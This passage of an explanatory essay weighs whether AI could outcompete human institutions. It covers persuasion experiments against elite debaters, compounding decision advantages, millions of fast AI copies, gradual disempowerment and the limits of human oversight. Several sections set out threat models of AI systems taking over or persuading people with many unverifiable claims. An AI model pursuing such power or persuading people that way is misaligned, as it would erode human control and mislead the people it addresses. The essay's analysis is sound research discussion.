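| 10–24 | 5.8 | 675,000 |
| 25–249 | 6.2 | 1,046,000 |
| 250 or more | 6.7 | 1,926,000 |

Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to matter less when decisions involve longer horizons or more people. But the chief executives of large firms, which involve more people, tend to score higher in intelligence than those of small firms. This may only be because large firms can outbid small ones for talented people, although they would have less reason to do so if intelligence were of little use to them.

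### How much of an institution's power comes from intelligence

Grace argues that people owe their power mainly to the knowledge, tools and ways of cooperating that societies build up over time. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. An AI twice as intelligent as any person would have the same technology as everyone else, plus whatever it could add.

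We should therefore compare an AI with a whole organisation. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even though John von Neumann, a scientist famous for his intelligence, worked on it. Grace concludes that an AI somewhat more capable than one person could contribute a lot to such a project but could not replace it.

Grace also doubts that intelligence gives individuals much power. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than people of average intelligence, but they don't run the world. She argues that the human range is wide in at least some skills, against the objection that people are too similar in ability for such comparisons to mean much. In chess, the best and worst players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, while an amateur is, by rough guesses, only 400 to 2,800 points above random play.

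Employers may also prefer a person to a slightly better AI if they can't predict what the AI will do. Suppose an AI manager earns a firm $50,000 a year more than a human would, but has an additional 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, which is more than the gain, so the firm does better with the human. The AI would be worth the risk if its advantage were much larger or if the firm had found a way to check it.

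Grace does not conclude that institutions are safe, because her best guess is that the tasks that matter leave a lot of room to improve on human performance, and that AI systems will surpass people at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating with one another. If so, AI may be even better placed to compete than its individual intelligence alone would imply.

### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

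Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who use AI. They expect AI to greatly outperform people only in the relatively few tasks where human limitations, such as slowness, are decisive. In many other tasks, they think people are already close to the best possible performance because most of the remaining error is irreducible.

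For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't clearly beat trained people at geopolitical forecasting or at persuading others to act against their own interest. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to their essay, describes these predictions as already false or soon to be. That is premature for forecasting, where AI has roughly matched the best people but not clearly beaten them. The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to their prediction.

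#### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading language models with several groups of human persuaders. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

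| Human opponents | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| The coached debaters, against an AI limited to human speed and length | 0.0 |

The last row is the most informative for comparing reasoning. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters (the 95% interval for the difference was −1.7 to 1.6 points). The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write.

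More text meant more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, whether or not the claims were true. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

Barak and Edelman were sceptical of AI's power to manipulate people, comparing the task to an adult talking a child out of a toy, where extra intelligence soon stops helping. These experiments show that human experts were well short of the limit of persuasion in text conversations, at least at human typing speed. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% came to support it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

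#### Whether this refutes the prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about people acting against their own interest, but participants lose nothing by changing their opinion about a policy. Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to testing it in another experiment, in which participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus, arguing that people often donate to charity willingly. Neither test shows whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous, so the exact prediction remains untested.

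The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. No effect on donations remained after about four and a half months.

As a rough calculation, suppose an election campaign talks to 10% of voters, and each point of agreement is worth a point of vote share, which is probably generous. Using AI instead of human persuaders would add about 0.6 points to the campaign's share if the conversations happen just before the vote, or 0.15 if they happen ten months earlier.

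The number of conversations could matter more than the quality of each one. The canvassers in the study earned £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation costs about £33, and talking to a million voters would cost £33 million. AI could probably do it for far less. But a million people would have to be willing to spend 14 minutes in such a conversation, which Hackenburg and colleagues consider hard to achieve outside a paid survey.

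Campaigns, companies and governments can all use persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues think it may shift power toward the organisations that can best afford it, or toward the developers, who can decide which positions their models will argue for. They add that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with rich ones. In each case, AI helps some institutions gain on others rather than defeating institutions in general.

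### The case for a decisive advantage

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that small intellectual advantages can quickly compound into large practical ones. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, a post on an internet forum, gives a version of this argument in which an AI could win without brilliant strategies, by making slightly better decisions, more consistently, than any group of people opposing it. The post's example is a team game in which every additional 1,500 rating points triple a player's odds of winning. An expert rated 14,000 who joins a game among players rated 2,000 has a 12,000-point advantage. That is eight steps of 1,500, so the expert's odds of winning are 3⁸, or 6,561, to 1.

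The edge in this example is enormous, so the example can't show that a slight edge is enough. By the same rule, a player with a 100-point advantage wins only about 52% of games and needs about 3,000 games to have a 98% chance of being ahead. The argument works only if the AI's small advantages add up over many separate decisions and its opponents can neither stop playing nor get the same help.

#### Many copies at human level

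AI might also win by running many copies at once. In a discussion on the blog Understanding AI, one participant imagines an AI that never becomes smarter than humans but thinks hundreds of times faster and never gets tired. Millions of copies could divide up the work, pursue a shared goal, and pay or persuade people to act for them. This would answer Grace's objection about the Manhattan Project, because the copies would be an organisation too.

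Another participant replies that fast thinking doesn't speed up physical work. A million AIs could design a rocket quickly, but somebody still has to build and test it. If a share s of a project consists of thinking, and the AI thinks k times as fast as people do, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k).

If an AI thinks 100 times as fast as humans and thinking takes up 40% of the work, the project finishes only about 1.7 times as fast. If thinking takes up 90%, it finishes about 9 times as fast. Others in the discussion point out that good models can reduce the need for tests. Engineers, for example, can build a skyscraper that stands without first building several that collapse.

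Grace thinks that whether AI systems could take over the world depends on how much thinking they do in total. A group of systems that together only just surpassed von Neumann would be unlikely to succeed, while a group that matched a million human civilisations probably could. She adds that only the thinking they do for their own goals counts, since most AI systems would be doing what their owners asked. The systems would also have to agree with one another, and they might face other AI systems that work for people.

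Copies of one AI also share its weaknesses, so a thousand of them may all make the same mistake where a thousand human managers would make different ones. Amateurs have exploited a blind spot in the Go program KataGo, and an opponent who found a similar flaw in a widely copied AI could exploit it everywhere at once.

### Handing over decisions one at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a plan by AI systems to seize power. Institutions give work and decisions to AI because it handles them better or faster, and those that hold back lose out to their competitors. Firms and governments may survive and even prosper, while the people in them matter less and less.

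Small advantages on individual decisions can add up to a large one. Suppose a company makes 30 kinds of decision, and giving each one to AI lowers its total costs by 1%. Keeping a human in charge of any one of them is cheap, but handing over all 30 cuts the company's costs by 26%. A rival that keeps people in charge of everything then has costs 35% higher than the company's.

Kulveit and colleagues list several pressures that add to the cost advantage. Companies can copy an AI worker immediately, but a human expert needs years of training. Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, and most of these have no equivalent for AI. If people expect AI to take over a skill, they have less reason to learn it, which makes AI more likely to take it over.

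In their view, the economy serves people reasonably well because it needs them. Labour receives about 60% of national income in the United States, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI did most of the work, people would lose their main source of income and much of their influence as consumers, voters and strikers. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that profited from AI could use their money to influence laws and culture, which would make it harder for people to regain their influence.

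Some people might still become richer in absolute terms even as people's share of economic influence shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worse case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford basic necessities.

#### Would institutions really give up control?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep people in charge, because AI that makes too many errors is bad for business. They point to self-driving cars. Waymo has a reputation for caution and leads the industry in safety, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But passengers and regulators notice car crashes quickly. A gradual loss of human influence might not show up as an error, and a company could profit from it.

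Narayanan and Kapoor think that requiring a person to approve every AI decision would usually fail, because either the person would approve decisions without checking them or less cautious competitors would win. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that people could oversee AI work closely once it becomes too fast, extensive and complicated to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor propose less demanding forms of control, such as audits, continuous monitoring, limits on what an AI can access, and automatic shutdown when something goes wrong. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether people can steer a system when they no longer make or review its individual decisions.

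Competitive pressure may also be weaker than Kulveit and colleagues assume. Economic selection can be very slow, and even in theory the best decision-maker doesn't always win. Grace adds that if AI is only slightly better than people with good tools, governments could more easily offset the pressure by subsidising human work or putting AI at a disadvantage. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while AI was still worse than people at many decisions, institutions would have no competitive reason to hand those decisions over.

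### When the two sides have different information

Real contests rarely give both sides the same information. Participants in the discussion on Understanding AI note that much of a company's knowledge is in private databases or spread among its employees. Some of it is tacit, meaning that the employees could not put it into words. An outside AI would have to collect it by asking people, and a company whose staff received oddly specific questions from a stranger would soon warn them not to answer. A sceptic in the discussion replies that large organisations are not good at resisting fraudulent emails, and that AI writes convincing ones.

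Keeping information private protects a company less well against an AI that it employs. To use the AI well, the company has to show it internal documents and let it observe how decisions are made. The more work the company hands over, the more of its private knowledge the AI has, and the fewer employees still learn how the business works. If rival companies all rent AI from the same developer, their secrets may also depend on that developer's honesty and security.

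People can still gather information in places that AI can't reach, such as a factory floor or a private dinner. Hindustan Times expects this advantage to last, but also expects AI to become better than any person at combining what people collect. The two abilities complement each other, so an institution with both should do better than an AI limited to public sources.

#### What cheap forecasts change

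AI already has a large advantage in cost and speed. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. If the AI is only as accurate as the humans, its advantage on any one question is small, because an organisation can afford $10,000 for an important decision.

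The advantage grows when a decision requires many forecasts. De Neufville points out that a single probability is of little use to someone who has to act. They also need to know what would make the event more or less likely, and how the alternatives compare. Suppose a company wants to know how each of ten plans would turn out under ten conditions. At the reported prices, 100 forecasts from superforecasters would cost at least $1 million and take almost two years if one team made them one at a time. FutureSearch could produce them for a few hundred dollars in about 17 hours. The comparison assumes that the AI's answers to such what-if questions are as good as its ordinary forecasts, but early research suggests they are worse.

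But a human-run company can buy the same 100 forecasts as its AI-run rival for a few hundred dollars. Cheap analysis therefore gives a lasting advantage mainly over institutions that don't use it, or that act on it only after the forecasts are out of date.

### Do people working with AI match AI alone?

An institution that combines people with AI can keep up with an all-AI rival only if the people improve its work, or at least don't hinder it. A reader of Grace's essay argues that people must eventually hinder it, because if AI is better than a person, then two AIs are better than a person and an AI.

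This doesn't follow, because a partner's value depends on its mistakes as well as its ability. Suppose a team takes a weighted average of an AI's estimate and a partner's, choosing the best weights, and that neither estimate is biased. Let a be the typical size of the AI's errors, h the typical size of the partner's errors, and ρ the correlation between them. The partner's estimate deserves a positive weight only if

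ρ < a/h.

| The AI's partner | Correlation between their errors | Reduction in the AI's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A person whose errors are twice as large | 0 | 20% |
| The same person | 0.5 | None |
| A person whose errors are ten times as large | 0 | 1% |
| An equally good AI of the same type | 0.9 | 5% |

A person who is clearly worse than the AI can therefore be a more useful partner than a second AI, if the person makes different mistakes. As AI improves, the person's contribution shrinks toward zero. The figures in the table also depend on the team knowing how much weight to give each partner. A manager who trusts their own judgement too much can make the team's estimate worse than the AI's alone.

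Chess seems to have gone through this change. Barak and Edelman report that teams of people and engines consistently beat engines alone during the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, an AI that taught itself chess, appeared in 2017 and engines became much stronger. They presume human partners would now contribute nothing.

In persuasion, the closest evidence concerns people who practised with an AI but could not use one during the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said instead. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The researchers had disabled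 copying and pasting, so we can infer little from this result about campaigners who can send AI-written text. They could presumably match the AI's speed, but only by letting it do most of the writing.

Forecasting is harder to judge because human forecasters already use AI. De Neufville says the top ones use it to find information and check their own analysis. If the professionals who nearly tied with bots in recent tournaments did the same, those results partly compare AI alone with people using AI. De Neufville now thinks the open question is how much human supervision AI forecasters still need. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he treats his firm's AI like another professional whose opinion improves his own. He believes human judgement still has an edge on questions that reach years ahead, although good AI forecasters are too new for anyone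 to have tested this properly.
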